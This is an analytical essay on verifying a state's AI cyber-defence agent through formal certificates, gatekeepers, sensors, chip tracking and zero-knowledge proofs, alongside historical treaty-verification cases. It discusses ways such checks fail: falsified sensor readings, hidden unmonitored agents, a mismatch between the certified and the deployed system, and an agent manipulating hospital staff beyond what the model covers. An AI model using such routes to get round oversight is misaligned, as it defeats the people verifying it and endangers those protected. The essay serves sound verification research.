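A gatekeeper that receives false information can approve a harmful action even if it applies the agreed model correctly. Suppose the model allows takedowns only of servers that are sending hostile traffic. If A's sensors report hostile traffic from a harmless server, the gatekeeper will let the agent disable it. Proponents have suggested sensors that provably detect tampering and then erase their secret keys, so that nobody can use the keys to sign false readings. But A could still send hostile traffic through the server, and an intact sensor would report it.

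A second sensor helps only if its errors are independent of the first's. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two components each fail at most once in `n` uses, independently, both fail together at most once in `n²`. If each fails at most once in 100 uses, both fail together at most once in 10,000. This calculation doesn't apply if A controls both sensors, because A can falsify both at once. If A runs one sensor and B runs the other, neither state can falsify both readings alone, but B could protect a hostile server by denying that the server sent anything. The states would need a rule for what happens when the sensors disagree.

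The hardest condition to establish is that A has no other agent. Everything in the certificate could be true while an unchecked system in another building attacks B. Scher and Thiergart think secret data centres may be hard to detect. They suggest tracking AI chips from the factory instead, because few companies make the chips. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras now, if governments let them in. Future chips could also report their location by answering signals from servers around the world. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 km away. This check again depends on keeping the chip's key secret.

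Scher and Thiergart focus mainly on finding large training runs, which need thousands of chips. A second takedown agent might need very few, especially if A could adapt a model that anyone can download, so chip tracking would probably miss it. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to work for a wide range of claims, and these may be B's best chance of learning about a small secret agent. But both methods would take time, and A could keep the project to a few trusted people. A could also use human hackers instead of AI.

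### Showing a proof without revealing the system

A won't want to hand B its agent, since B could study it for weaknesses or copy it. In principle, A can avoid this with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In the 1980s cryptographers showed that, under standard assumptions, this is possible for any statement with a proof that a computer can check quickly. A certificate is a proof of this kind, so the states could proceed as follows:

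1. A publishes the fingerprint of its agent.
2. A proves in zero knowledge that it has an agent with that fingerprint and a valid certificate for it under the agreed model.
3. Secure chips in A's data centre report that the agent they are running has the same fingerprint.

The chips' report needs trusted hardware, because cryptography alone cannot show what a machine in A is running. The zero-knowledge proof also takes much more computation than an ordinary one. Current verification tools for neural networks mostly give a verdict without a proof, so A might have to prove in zero knowledge that it ran the entire tool correctly. Ammann writes in a 2026 thesis that existing work on zero-knowledge proofs and confidential computing is relevant, but that adapting it to the scale needed requires further work.

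A would have less to hide if it used a gatekeeper. It could publish the gatekeeper's code and keep the agent secret, because the guarantee doesn't depend on how the agent works. The remaining sensitive information would be A's choice of targets. For each takedown, A could prove in zero knowledge that the target passed the agreed check, without naming the server, and B could count the proofs to enforce the annual limit. This would work only if the gatekeeper could run the check without secret information from B, such as which servers support hospitals. Otherwise the states would need to combine this method with a private computation on both sides' data.

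Confidential computing is a simpler arrangement. A and B approve a program, and a protected area of a chip runs it on A's agent and B's model without showing either state the other's data. It is also more practical today because the chips exist, but both states have to trust the manufacturer, and two rivals may not be able to find one they both trust.

### What AI has made cheaper

AI systems have become much better at finding proofs, which is the part of the work that rivals least need to trust. A paper on olympiad-level mathematical proofs appeared in *Nature* in November 2025, and Ammann's thesis treats such progress as an opportunity to verify far more software. Doug Webbe and Stanley Bak built Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition, in two months with an AI coding assistant, mostly running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. It settled 3,108 tasks, only 56 fewer than the winner,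 and is not on the list of tools with errors. Bak is an expert and one of the competition's organisers, so this doesn't show that anyone could do the same. But it suggests that B could build its own verification tool with fairly little effort and would not have to rely on A's.

AI can also help when no one can write down a direct proof. According to Ammann's thesis, a closed-form proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be infeasible. Instead, engineers can train a second network to act as the certificate. It assigns a number to every state of the grid, and the number must fall at each step until the grid settles, like the height of a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl. Finding such a function is hard, but checking that the number always falls is easier. The competition includes this kind of check for a simulated drone with four rotors, using a network of 275 parameters,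 far fewer than a national power grid would need.

The effort needed to decide what to prove has fallen less than the effort needed to prove it. Ammann writes that as proof search scales up, the trust base "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and people have to audit those carefully. AI also adds to the amount that needs checking. Her thesis cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics program by itself, which the researchers estimated would take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks. ARIA is funding tools to show auditors unusual cases and hidden assumptions, but A's and B's auditors would come from governments with opposed interests. Faster proofs would not help them agree sooner on whether a booking system running at half speed counts as an outage.

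### The critics and the replies

Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* is the most detailed criticism of the approach. It responds to Dalrymple and colleagues and to an earlier paper by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, *Provably Safe Systems*. Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world, that the worst threats are too complex to model, that the necessary data won't be available, that AI will help too late, and that people can't easily check a proof about a real machine.

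To support the claim about the physical world, he points out that drones and DNA synthesisers come with no proof that they can't do harm, although such proofs would be very valuable. Driverless cars don't come with proof that they won't crash either, despite heavy investment by companies. He would accept formal models as a source of rough estimates, but says most proponents promise a failure rate of zero. Agustín Martínez Suñé replied that Dalrymple and colleagues don't promise this, since their specifications can include probabilities of harm.

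Ammann adds that there are several kinds of proof between certainty and a mere estimate. Some show that a statement is true, such as that two machines never run at once, and others show that a probability is below a fixed bound. The weakest show only that a calculation would reach a correct bound if it ran long enough. The first two kinds would be useful to B, but the last wouldn't help much, because B couldn't tell whether A's calculation had run long enough. The reply is fair to Dalrymple and colleagues, but it doesn't remove Dickson's point that even a bound on a probability holds only in the model, as the disagreement over `p` showed.

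Dickson illustrates the problem of complexity with the task of predicting whether a new virus would harm people. In 2022, researchers simulated one very simple cell, made of 2 billion atoms, for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus can take years to do its damage. A reader replied that the proposal concerns narrower questions, such as whether a DNA synthesiser is making something harmful, which don't require simulating a body.

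Ammann argues more generally that a model can leave out most of the detail. Her example is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The hardest part to simulate was the contact between the soft rubber and the ball, which the researchers approximated with three extra springs. The approximation was good enough for the robot to win some matches against people, although Ammann acknowledges that its error had no certified limit. The lack of a limit matters a great deal here, because B's hospitals can't tolerate modelling errors as a table-tennis robot can.

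In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says the biological proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because scientists don't yet know what much of our genetic material does. Commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, he called it "risible" to claim that cautious models can cover the real world and still prove anything useful. He does support using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety. The takedown agent falls between the biological and software cases. People built the servers and can in principle know exactly how they work, but whether an outage harms a patient depends on how nurses respond.

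Dickson makes a similar argument about data. Google's scientists needed 1.4 petabytes to map one millionth of a human brain, so he doubts that anyone will soon have enough information to start a precise simulation of a person. Ammann answers that a model can allow for ranges instead of exact values, but this works better for a power grid than for a person. For A and B, though, most of the missing data already exists in B's hospitals, and B has reasons not to share it.

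Dickson also expects AI to come too late to help. He accepts that AI will improve theorem proving, but says the real obstacles are modelling and specification, on which experts have already spent something like millions of hours. He thinks even AI systems as good as human experts wouldn't change this quickly, and only a system far beyond people would. Ammann thinks it is reasonable to expect AI tools to speed up modelling soon, but accepts that people can disagree about how much. Events since 2024 partly support both views. AI now writes proofs and verification software much faster than before, as Dickson allowed, but there is less evidence that it can produce correct models of the physical world.

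Dickson's remaining objection, that a proof may not describe the system actually in use, has held up best. Dalrymple and colleagues had said that certificates need only minimal trust between the parties. Dickson concludes that proofs about real systems would need intensive and continuous physical inspections, with access to hardware and source code, which AI companies are unlikely to accept. Ammann's 2026 thesis treats this as an open research problem.

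Dickson takes the need for inspections as a reason to look elsewhere for safety, but two rival states would need inspectors under almost any agreement about AI. A proof could reduce how much the inspectors have to look at. With a gatekeeper, they would check that it runs the right code, that nothing bypasses it and that its sensors work, instead of judging whether A's whole agent is safe. Scher and Thiergart think that verifying many agreements on AI is likely feasible even soon, given strong political will and some participation from the states under inspection. They don't expect technology to remove the need for access. A might still refuse to let B's inspectors into the data centre that defends its networks.

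## Models that states have used in past negotiations

Even if B could be sure which system A was running, the certificate would still depend on a model both states had accepted. No rivals have yet agreed on one for checking AI, but governments have argued over models of nuclear explosions, air pollution and a river. The table sorts five such cases by whether the main disagreement was over vocabulary, dynamics, limits or facts, the same four kinds as before.

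| Case | Who built the model | Main disagreement | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on nuclear tests, 1974–1990 | Each side separately | Dynamics: how strongly an explosion shakes distant instruments | Joint measurements, as the Cold War wound down |
| European air-pollution treaties, 1994 and 1999 | An institute with members from East and West | Limits: how much each country must cut | Governments signed national ceilings |
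| Fees for deep-seabed mining, late 1970s | Researchers at MIT | Dynamics, then limits: what mining would earn, and who should get it | Agreement on fees, in a treaty the United States rejected |
| Studies of Ethiopia's Nile dam, from 2013 | Consultants hired by three governments | Limits: the baseline for harm | No agreement, and Ethiopia filled the reservoir |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Each side separately | Dynamics: how fast Iran could make material for a bomb | The text limited things that inspectors could count |

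### The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974, limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. They settled the number quickly. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) recounts that the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Before the Soviets could answer, Henry Kissinger raised the offer to 150 because the defence secretary had insisted on it overnight. The two governments then took 16 years to agree on how to tell whether a test had stayed under the limit.

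They intended to rely mainly on seismometers. Seismologists first work out a magnitude, `m_b`, from the size of the waves that reach stations around the world. They then use a formula to convert the magnitude into a yield, `Y`, in kilotons. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give the published formulas for the main Soviet and American test sites:

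- Semipalatinsk, Kazakhstan: `m_b = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y`
- Nevada: `m_b = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y`

Suppose the stations record a Soviet test with a magnitude of 6.1. The Semipalatinsk formula gives `log Y = (6.1 − 4.45) / 0.75 = 2.2`, a yield of about 158 kilotons, which is close enough to the limit for measurement error to explain the difference. The Nevada formula gives `log Y = (6.1 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.69`, a yield of about 491 kilotons, more than three times the limit.

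The formulas differ because of the rock under the two sites. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, explains that Nevada lies in a geologically young region where the deep rock is unusually hot, perhaps partly molten, and absorbs much of the energy of passing seismic waves. Semipalatinsk stands on old, cold rock that transmits the waves strongly, so an explosion there looks much larger from a distance than an equal one in Nevada. American seismologists had derived their formula from US tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, where the rock is also hot. They had already seen it fail in Alaska, where it gave a yield of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton US explosion in 1965.

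The treaty's protocol required each side to give the other the yields of two tests from every geologically distinct testing area, which would have let seismologists calibrate the formula for each area. But the exchange depended on ratification, and the Senate didn't ratify the treaty, partly because senators doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests accurately. The yields would have settled those doubts. The two sides didn't exchange any until June 1988.

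Without such data, each side had to take the other's word, which neither wanted to do. In 1960, during earlier talks, the Soviet delegation reported that a 660-ton chemical explosion in Central Asia had produced the same signal as a 5-kiloton nuclear test in Nevada. The American physicist Albert Latter refused to accept this because the Soviets gave no confirming details. Khalturin and colleagues note that the Soviet claim makes sense now that seismologists know how much the two regions differ.

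When the limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force unit that monitors foreign tests began to report Soviet explosions well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration complained in private, and the Soviet government rejected the complaint. In 1977 the unit's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the formula needed a correction, but it recommended only about half of what the seismic data suggested because it wanted to be sure of never underestimating a Soviet test. The resulting model was cautious in the sense that guaranteed-safe AI proposals recommend, but it made legal Soviet tests near the limit look like violations. From 1981 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

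Some American seismologists publicly disagreed with the government's correction. In *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, published in *Physics Today*, Evernden and Marsh (1987) wrote that the government had set it at 0.2 magnitude units "by bureaucratic fiat", when the right value for Semipalatinsk was 0.45. The largest Soviet tests after 1976 had magnitudes of about 6.2. Under their version of the Nevada formula for large explosions, `log Y = 1.25 m_b − 4.95`, a test of that magnitude had a yield of about 355 kilotons with the government's correction and about 173 kilotons with theirs.

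| Correction subtracted from the magnitude | Estimated yield of a test with magnitude 6.2 |
|---|---|
| None | 631 kilotons |
| 0.2 (the official value) | 355 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 230 kilotons |
| 0.45 (Evernden and Marsh) | 173 kilotons |

They reached 0.45 by two independent methods. One used surface waves, which travel near the top of the Earth and largely avoid the hot rock. The other used the travel times of the deeper waves, because the conditions that weaken those waves also delay them. They also argued that Soviet weapon designers faced the same physics as American ones and would need a similar mix of large and small tests, and that the two programmes look alike only if the correction is large. This last argument assumes that Soviet designers thought as American ones did, which an opponent had no reason to accept.

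Even with the larger correction, the five biggest recent Soviet tests averaged about 175 kilotons. Evernden and Marsh attributed the excess over the 150-kiloton limit to details of the rock or small errors in the formula, and said that testing at 175 instead of 150 would bring no technical advantage. The Office of Technology Assessment gave a better answer by comparing Soviet tests with American ones. About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above the limit, and about as many American tests did when analysts applied the same methods to them. If a country tests right at the limit, measurement error will push about half of the estimates over it.

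*The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, argues that the pattern of tests at one part of the Kazakh site strongly suggested violations. According to the paper, the Carter administration introduced the correction because it did not want to challenge Moscow directly. Reagan administration officials also emphasized the uncertainty of seismic estimates, which they described as a factor of two, and told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might really be 300. But a country that cheats can't choose the direction of the error. A 300-kiloton test had about 1 chance in 40 of measuring at or below the 150-kiloton limit, and the same chance of measuring above 600.

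The administration wanted a different method, called CORRTEX. Technicians bury an electrical cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb and estimate the yield from how fast the spreading shock wave crushes and shortens the cable. The United States and the Soviet Union tried this in the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, when each sent scientists to measure an explosion at the other's test site. Press reports put the CORRTEX result for the Nevada test at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the 150-kiloton limit. Distant Soviet seismic stations measured the same test at 140. The American ambassador said that the yield was clearly below 150, while the Soviet news agency TASS said that the Americans' preferred method showed that they had cheated. Both readings were within the 30% error that the United States claimed for CORRTEX.

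The Soviet Union also handed over the yields of five past tests, and a Soviet journal published others in 1989. For four of these, a seismic station in Norway had recorded a type of wave that stays in the Earth's crust, and the seismic estimates were all within 30% of the announced yields. In February 1990 the US government's annual report on Soviet compliance dropped the word "likely" and said only that "past evidence suggested" violations. The two governments agreed on a verification protocol allowing both the cable and seismometers, and in September the Senate unanimously consented to ratification.

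Better data clearly helped end the dispute, but the Cold War was ending at the same time. Van der Vink and Paine argue that officials who wanted to keep testing used doubts about the formula to delay a complete ban, and that the quarrel was never really about seismology. They quote Frank Gaffney, a former senior Pentagon official, saying in 1988 that time spent on irrelevant monitoring techniques made demands for a full ban easier to resist. Both authors had a stake in the matter. Van der Vink had directed the study for Congress and then worked for a consortium that ran seismic stations in the Soviet Union, and Paine's organisation, the Natural Resources Defense Council, supported a test ban.

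Later evidence still favours the seismologists. *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses* (2020), a re-analysis of tests at one part of the Kazakh site, reports a very good fit with yields that Russia announced in the early 1990s. The treaty mattered little by the time it came into force, because the Soviet Union had carried out its last test seven weeks earlier, on 24 October 1990. The United States therefore never used the new protocol on a Soviet explosion.

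### Acid rain and the RAINS model

Sulphur dioxide from power stations can drift for hundreds of kilometres before it falls as acid rain, often in another country. European governments first agreed to limit it in 1985, when 21 of them promised to cut emissions or cross-border flows by 30%. According to *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe*, they did this without an integrated model. A uniform cut is easy to negotiate but wasteful, because a tonne of sulphur does much more damage in some places than in others.

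The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna, offered a way to do better. Scientific organisations from both sides of the Cold War, including the American and Soviet academies, had founded it in 1972. Its RAINS model worked in four steps:

1. It estimated each country's emissions from the fuel it burned and the filters it used.
2. It calculated where the pollution would fall, using results from a weather model at the Norwegian Meteorological Institute.
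3. It compared the amount falling on each area with the area's critical load, the most that its lakes and soils could absorb without lasting harm.
4. It searched for the cheapest set of national cuts that would bring pollution down to a chosen target.

Suppose one country's filters cost €500 for each tonne of sulphur they remove, and 20% of its sulphur lands on a sensitive lake. Another country's filters cost €200 a tonne, but only 5% of its sulphur reaches the lake. Keeping a tonne out of the lake costs €2,500 in the first country (500 ÷ 0.2) and €4,000 in the second (200 ÷ 0.05). Under the model, the first country would therefore cut more, even though its filters are more expensive. The model would not determine whether that country should also pay for the cuts.

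Governments used RAINS in this way for the 1994 Oslo Protocol on sulphur and the 1999 Gothenburg Protocol. According to IIASA (2021), the Gothenburg Protocol set ceilings for four pollutants at once. For the Oslo Protocol, negotiators worked from a scenario that would close 60% of the gap between pollution and critical loads, a target chosen politically. They then bargained over national ceilings, and some governments promised less than the scenario assigned to them. The disagreement was mostly about limits, and the model provided a starting point for bargaining but did not decide the result.

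RAINS was acceptable partly because no government owned it and governments supplied much of the data about their own energy use and ecosystems. Europe had had a shared programme for measuring air pollution since the late 1970s, so the negotiators were already working from the same observations. It also helped that nearly every country both caused pollution and suffered from it, although not equally. Britain, for example, sent much more pollution to Scandinavia than it received from there.

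IIASA's *The RAINS Model* claims that governments could not have negotiated the later agreement on several pollutants without such a model. This is the institute's assessment of its own work, and it is hard to test. Governments can start without a model, as they did with the 1985 sulphur agreement and the convention on protecting the ozone layer. The need for a model was clearer once they were trading four pollutants against one another in dozens of countries.

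The RAINS case is also weaker evidence about rivals than it first looks. Scientists from East and West worked on the model in the 1980s, but governments first built a treaty around it in 1994, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. An error in RAINS might lose a country money or fish but would not leave it open to attack, so governments could accept considerable uncertainty. Suutari, Amann and colleagues later analysed the uncertainty in two RAINS scenarios in *From Economic Activities to Critical Load Exceedances in Europe*, with funding from the British government.

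### Fees for mining the deep seabed

Between 1973 and 1982, more than 150 states negotiated a treaty on the law of the sea. One of the hardest questions was who should profit from the metal-rich nodules on the deep ocean floor. Most states agreed that the nodules belonged to all humanity, so mining companies would have to pay an international authority. Developing countries expected large profits and wanted high payments. Industrial countries, whose governments got much of their information from the mining companies, said that high payments would keep the industry from starting.

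Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had built a computer model of the costs and revenues of a mining project. Users could enter proposed fees, royalties and profit shares, and the model would calculate the company's return and the authority's income. Nobody had ever run a commercial mine of this kind, so every estimate was partly a guess, but everyone was using the same estimates.

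*Getting to Yes*, by the negotiation scholars Roger Fisher and William Ury, contains the best-known story about the model. India proposed that companies pay $60 million for each site before mining began, and the United States wanted no initial fee. The model showed that India's proposal would make mining almost impossible, because companies would pay five years before they earned anything. If investors require a return of 15% a year, $60 million paid five years early has to bring in about $121 million by the time mining starts. The Indian delegate said he would reconsider. The model also showed that companies could afford some initial fee, and the Americans changed their position too.

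James Sebenius, who had served on the American delegation, studied this case and three others. In *The computer as mediator* (Sebenius 1982), he argues that a model which seems independent and credible can do some of the work of a human mediator. The parties can learn about the problem from it and use it to find deals that leave both better off. It also lets a negotiator give way to a calculation instead of to an opponent, which is easier to explain at home. The MIT model's independence was open to doubt, because it came from an American university programme with US government funding, but it probably gained credibility by producing results that were awkward for Washington.

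Here the states first disagreed about dynamics, meaning what a mine would earn under given terms. Once they agreed on an answer, they could bargain over how to divide the money, and they wrote a detailed schedule of payments into the draft treaty. In 1982, however, the Reagan administration refused to sign. It objected to the powers of the international authority and to rules that would make companies transfer technology, neither of which the model covered. Sebenius had warned that the rationality models provide may be irrelevant when the negotiators' basic values or ideologies clash.

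The agreed model was also wrong. Both sides had expected commercial mining to begin within a decade or so, but it did not, and in 1994 the parties set aside the whole payment schedule in a new agreement. The model had helped negotiators agree, but that did not mean it could predict what a mine would earn.

### Studies of the Nile dam

Ethiopia began building the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam on the Blue Nile in 2011. Egypt depends on the Nile for almost all of its water and feared that the dam would reduce the flow, especially while the reservoir filled. In 2013 an international panel of experts recommended studies of the dam's effects on water, the environment and people's livelihoods. Egypt, Sudan and Ethiopia agreed to commission them jointly, which seemed a promising way to turn a political dispute into a technical one.

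The three governments picked two European firms for the studies in April 2015, but one of them, the Dutch institute Deltares, soon withdrew. River Resource Hub's *Citing Lack of Independence, Experts Pull Out of Ethiopia's GERD* reports that Deltares left over doubts about independence. That December the governments replaced it with a French company, according to ENR's *French Firm Artelia Picked to Replace Deltares on Ethiopia's Grand Renaissance Dam*. The studies then had to wait until all three governments had agreed on the methods.

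In November 2017 water ministers met in Cairo but failed to approve the consultants' inception report, which set out the plan for their work. Sudan's minister, Mutaz Musa, said that Sudan and Ethiopia had several objections, with the baseline data at the top of the list (Sudan Tribune 2017). The governments were deadlocked over what to measure the dam's effects against before the consultants had estimated those effects.

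The baseline mattered so much because of a 1959 treaty between Egypt and Sudan. It gave Egypt 55.5 billion cubic metres of water a year and Sudan 18.5 billion, and left nothing for Ethiopia, where most of the water comes from. Ethiopia had never accepted the treaty. Sudan had not been using its full share, and the unused water flowed on to Egypt.

Suppose that Egypt would receive 54 billion cubic metres of water in some year with the dam in place, and that 5 billion of its usual supply had been Sudan's unused water.

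| Baseline | Egypt's water at the baseline | Egypt's loss |
|---|---|---|
| What Egypt has been receiving | 60.5 billion m³ | 6.5 billion m³ |
| Egypt's share under the 1959 treaty | 55.5 billion m³ | 1.5 billion m³ |
| A smaller share that the three states might negotiate, say 50 billion | 50 billion m³ | None |

The three rows describe the same river and dam. Under the first baseline, Sudan's future use of its own water would count as damage from the dam. Under either of the first two, Ethiopia would be accepting a treaty it had rejected for decades. Hydrology could not settle which baseline to use, and the governments could not delegate the choice to a French engineering firm without letting it decide part of what they were negotiating. The baseline for B's clinic raised the same problem.

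Egypt, Sudan and Ethiopia kept trying technical remedies. In May 2018 they agreed to set up a scientific committee (*Egypt, Sudan, Ethiopia agree study of contentious Nile dam*, 2018). Enterprise's *GERD consultants threaten to withdraw from study* (2018), citing an Egyptian newspaper, reports that by November the consultants were threatening to quit if the three governments kept disagreeing over their reports. Egypt told the Security Council that Ethiopia had thwarted every attempt to carry out the studies (United Nations, 2020). Ethiopia did have less reason to hurry, because the dam was rising in the meantime.

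The International Crisis Group's *Bridging the Gap* (2019) suggested that the states first agree on how fast to fill the reservoir without harming the countries downstream, and negotiate a wider framework for sharing the river later. They did not manage the first step, and Ethiopia began filling the reservoir in 2020 and opened the dam in September 2025 without a binding agreement. Caruso (2023), in *The Law, History, Politics and Geopolitics behind Africa's Largest Hydropower Project*, concludes that a solution now depends on more than technical factors, because all three governments have used the dispute for other purposes, such as national legitimacy and territorial quarrels.

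### Breakout time and the Iran deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. American officials judged the deal largely by its effect on "breakout time", the time Iran would need to produce enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb. They said the deal would lengthen it from two or three months to at least a year.

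Nobody can measure breakout time in advance, so each government had to calculate it. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units. Producing 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90% takes about 5,400 units if the starting material is natural uranium and the waste contains 0.3% of the useful isotope. Under the deal, Iran could stockpile the equivalent of 300 kilograms of slightly enriched uranium compound, which reduces the effort to about 4,400 units. It could enrich with 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type. If each delivers 0.9 units a year, together they deliver about 4,550, so Iran would need a little under 12 months.

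Each of those numbers is open to argument. If a skilled designer needs only 20 kilograms, the estimate falls to about 8 months. If each old centrifuge produces only 0.7 units a year, the estimate rises to about 15 months. Critics also pointed out that Iran could reinstall some of the thousands of centrifuges it had stored. Iran denied wanting a bomb and was unlikely to sign a text that described how quickly it could build one.

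The negotiators avoided the problem by leaving breakout time out of the deal. It limited the number and type of centrifuges, the enrichment level (3.67%) and the size of the stockpile. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency could count the machines and weigh the uranium without any theory of how Iran might make a bomb. Each government could put the same limits into its own model and decide whether they were strict enough.

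Counts are proxies for breakout time, which can change even when the counts don't. Newer centrifuges enrich several times as fast, so the text had to name the permitted type and restrict research on the others. The parties also set up a joint commission, which interpreted the counting rules. It decided, for example, that some low-enriched uranium stuck in waste would not count towards the 300 kilograms. These were small disputes over definitions, which a committee could settle.

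The arrangement worked, but Donald Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018, while the inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. He complained that the main restrictions would expire and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles. Both complaints were about the terms and did not depend on how anyone calculated breakout time. Iran exceeded the stockpile limit a year after he withdrew.

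### Why some models settled the argument

An independent author does not guarantee that states will accept a model. All three governments in the Nile dispute chose the foreign consultants, who produced only a plan. Both sides accepted the MIT model, although it came from one of the interested countries.

The kind of disagreement explains more of these outcomes. When the parties disagreed about how a system behaves, someone could eventually take a measurement or run a calculation that the other side could check. The seismologists needed explosions of known yield, and a handful made the official correction very hard to defend. On the Nile, more data would not have helped, because the countries disagreed about what each was entitled to.

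RAINS does not fit this explanation easily, since European governments also disagreed about limits and still signed. They bargained over the limits openly and used the model to work out what each proposal would cost. The Nile governments instead tried to settle an entitlement inside a technical study, where any concession would look like an admission about the past. A and B could repeat the Nile governments' mistake if they asked their engineers to agree on a default utility for B's clinics.

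Who produces the data also seems to matter. In 1958 experts from East and West agreed in Geneva on how well a network of seismic stations could detect underground nuclear tests. A few months later the United States announced, based on its latest explosions in Nevada, that detection would be much harder than the experts had thought. The new data were largely right, at least for Nevada, but the Soviet Union suspected a pretext, and the dispute contributed to the failure of the first talks on a complete ban. Thirty years later, scientists from both countries watched the instruments at each other's test sites, which made a similar correction easier to accept.

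A simpler explanation, which fits nearly all of these cases, is that governments accept a model when they already want a deal. The United States stopped disputing Soviet yields when relations improved, European governments had committed to cutting pollution before they used RAINS, and Ethiopia gained from delay. On this view, a model helps willing governments find terms but doesn't create the wish for a deal. The seabed talks are the best evidence against this explanation, because the model seems to have changed what both delegations thought was in their interest.

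We can't tell from five cases which of these explanations is right, because the successes differ from the failure in several ways at once and each explanation fits at least one case badly. The sample is also biased towards negotiations in which a model played a visible part, because one where someone proposed a model and everybody ignored it would leave little trace. Much of the evidence comes from participants, including IIASA on its own model, Sebenius on talks he attended, and ministers explaining a failed meeting to their countries' newspapers.

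These five cases differ from the problem of "attack" in two ways that matter more than there being only five. First, vocabulary was never the main obstacle, because everyone knew what a kiloton, a tonne of sulphur or a centrifuge was. Second, although a government might have tried to cheat, none of these models had to withstand a planner that could search millions of options for places where the model was wrong.

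## Whether disputes over the model would replace disputes over the AI

The United States and the Soviet Union quickly agreed on a 150-kiloton limit for nuclear tests and then argued for 16 years about how to measure one. A sceptic could expect the same of A and B. They would stop arguing about whether A's agent is dangerous and start arguing about the model that says it is safe. The sceptic's argument has four steps:

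1. Once compliance means passing a check against a model, a state can dispute compliance only by disputing the model, the limits, or the link between the certificate and the system in use.
2. States have motives to dispute these things.
3. Evidence that both states accept often can't settle such disputes in time.
4. So mistrust moves from the AI to the model and does not shrink.

### Testing the four steps

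B can rerun the proof checker, so it can't plausibly deny that A's proof is valid. If B still thinks its hospitals are in danger, it almost certainly believes that the model misdescribes its networks, that the 1% limit is too high, or that A is running a different system from the one the proof covers.

But states also quarrel about things that no check covers. Donald Trump left the Iran deal and Ronald Reagan rejected the seabed treaty over terms that had nothing to do with a model. A and B could likewise settle every question about the model and still disagree about other terms.

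The second step holds for many states but not all. B loses almost nothing by overstating the risk of a takedown, and Ethiopia gained from delay while it was building its dam. These motives are weaker when the same model binds both sides, as it does for car companies that argue about following distances. More importantly, B would have the same motives without a model, and could still try to hamper its rival's AI by calling it reckless.

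A model does make it harder to complain in bad faith. The charge that an AI is reckless is hard to refute, but a few thousand tests on a copy of B's networks could contradict a claim that each takedown carries a 1 in 1,000 risk. A model also lets people outside government join the dispute. Evernden and Marsh could publicly challenge their own government's correction for Soviet tests because it was a number they could compare with theirs.

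The third step depends on what the dispute is about. Data helped end the argument over Soviet yields, but A and B might wait centuries for enough takedowns to settle `p`. Data would not have helped at all in the dispute over the Nile.

A might replace its agent every few months, whereas the rock under the Soviet test site stayed the same for 16 years. But the joint model mostly describes B's networks, which change more slowly than A's agent, so the two sides may still have time to settle disputes over it. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that once people have satisfactory specifications and scalable methods of proof, checking each new system will cost much less. If A replaced its agent four times a year for five years, B would have to assess 20 systems without a joint model. With one, the two sides would have a single model to argue about, and a program would check 20 certificates. The saving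 disappears if a new agent can do something the model has no variable for, such as phoning a clinic's staff and persuading them to unplug a server.

The fourth step doesn't follow from the other three. Even a dispute that nobody can settle may be smaller than the one it replaced. By the late 1980s, much of the argument over Soviet tests had come down to whether to subtract 0.2 or 0.45 from a seismic magnitude. Both governments had said in 1976 that they would observe the limit while the treaty awaited ratification, and neither went back to much larger tests. Their distrust of each other's word did less damage, though it was about as strong as before.

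A small disagreement can still block an agreement, and the Senate withheld its consent until 1990. A joint model could also make relations worse in one respect. Once there is a signed agreement, B's fear of A's agent can become an accusation that A has broken it, and B's government may feel that it has to act. The American reports of "likely" Soviet violations were accusations of this kind, and they rested on a formula that overstated the yields.

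### What is easier about arguing over a model

Defenders of joint models can reply that a dispute over a model is better than a dispute over the AI itself. The states can have it before A switches its agent on, when nobody has been hurt and A can change a number more easily than it could later withdraw a system that its forces rely on. Both sides can read the model, and they can accept one part of it, such as how servers exchange traffic, while leaving `p` open. Either side can also prove an objection with a counterexample, a case that the model gets wrong.

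Dalrymple and colleagues give a reason to think the model will usually be easier to read than the AI. The rules of chess are much simpler than any program that plays chess well, and a description of an agent's surroundings may likewise be simpler than the agent. They add that whether this holds in a given field is an empirical question. A country's hospitals are much more complicated than chess, but B's engineers would at least be reading about things they know.

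These advantages apply unevenly to the four kinds of disagreement.

| Disagreement over | Can the states have it before deployment? | Does a readable document help? | Can they split it into parts? | Can a counterexample settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often, though rare events need many tests |
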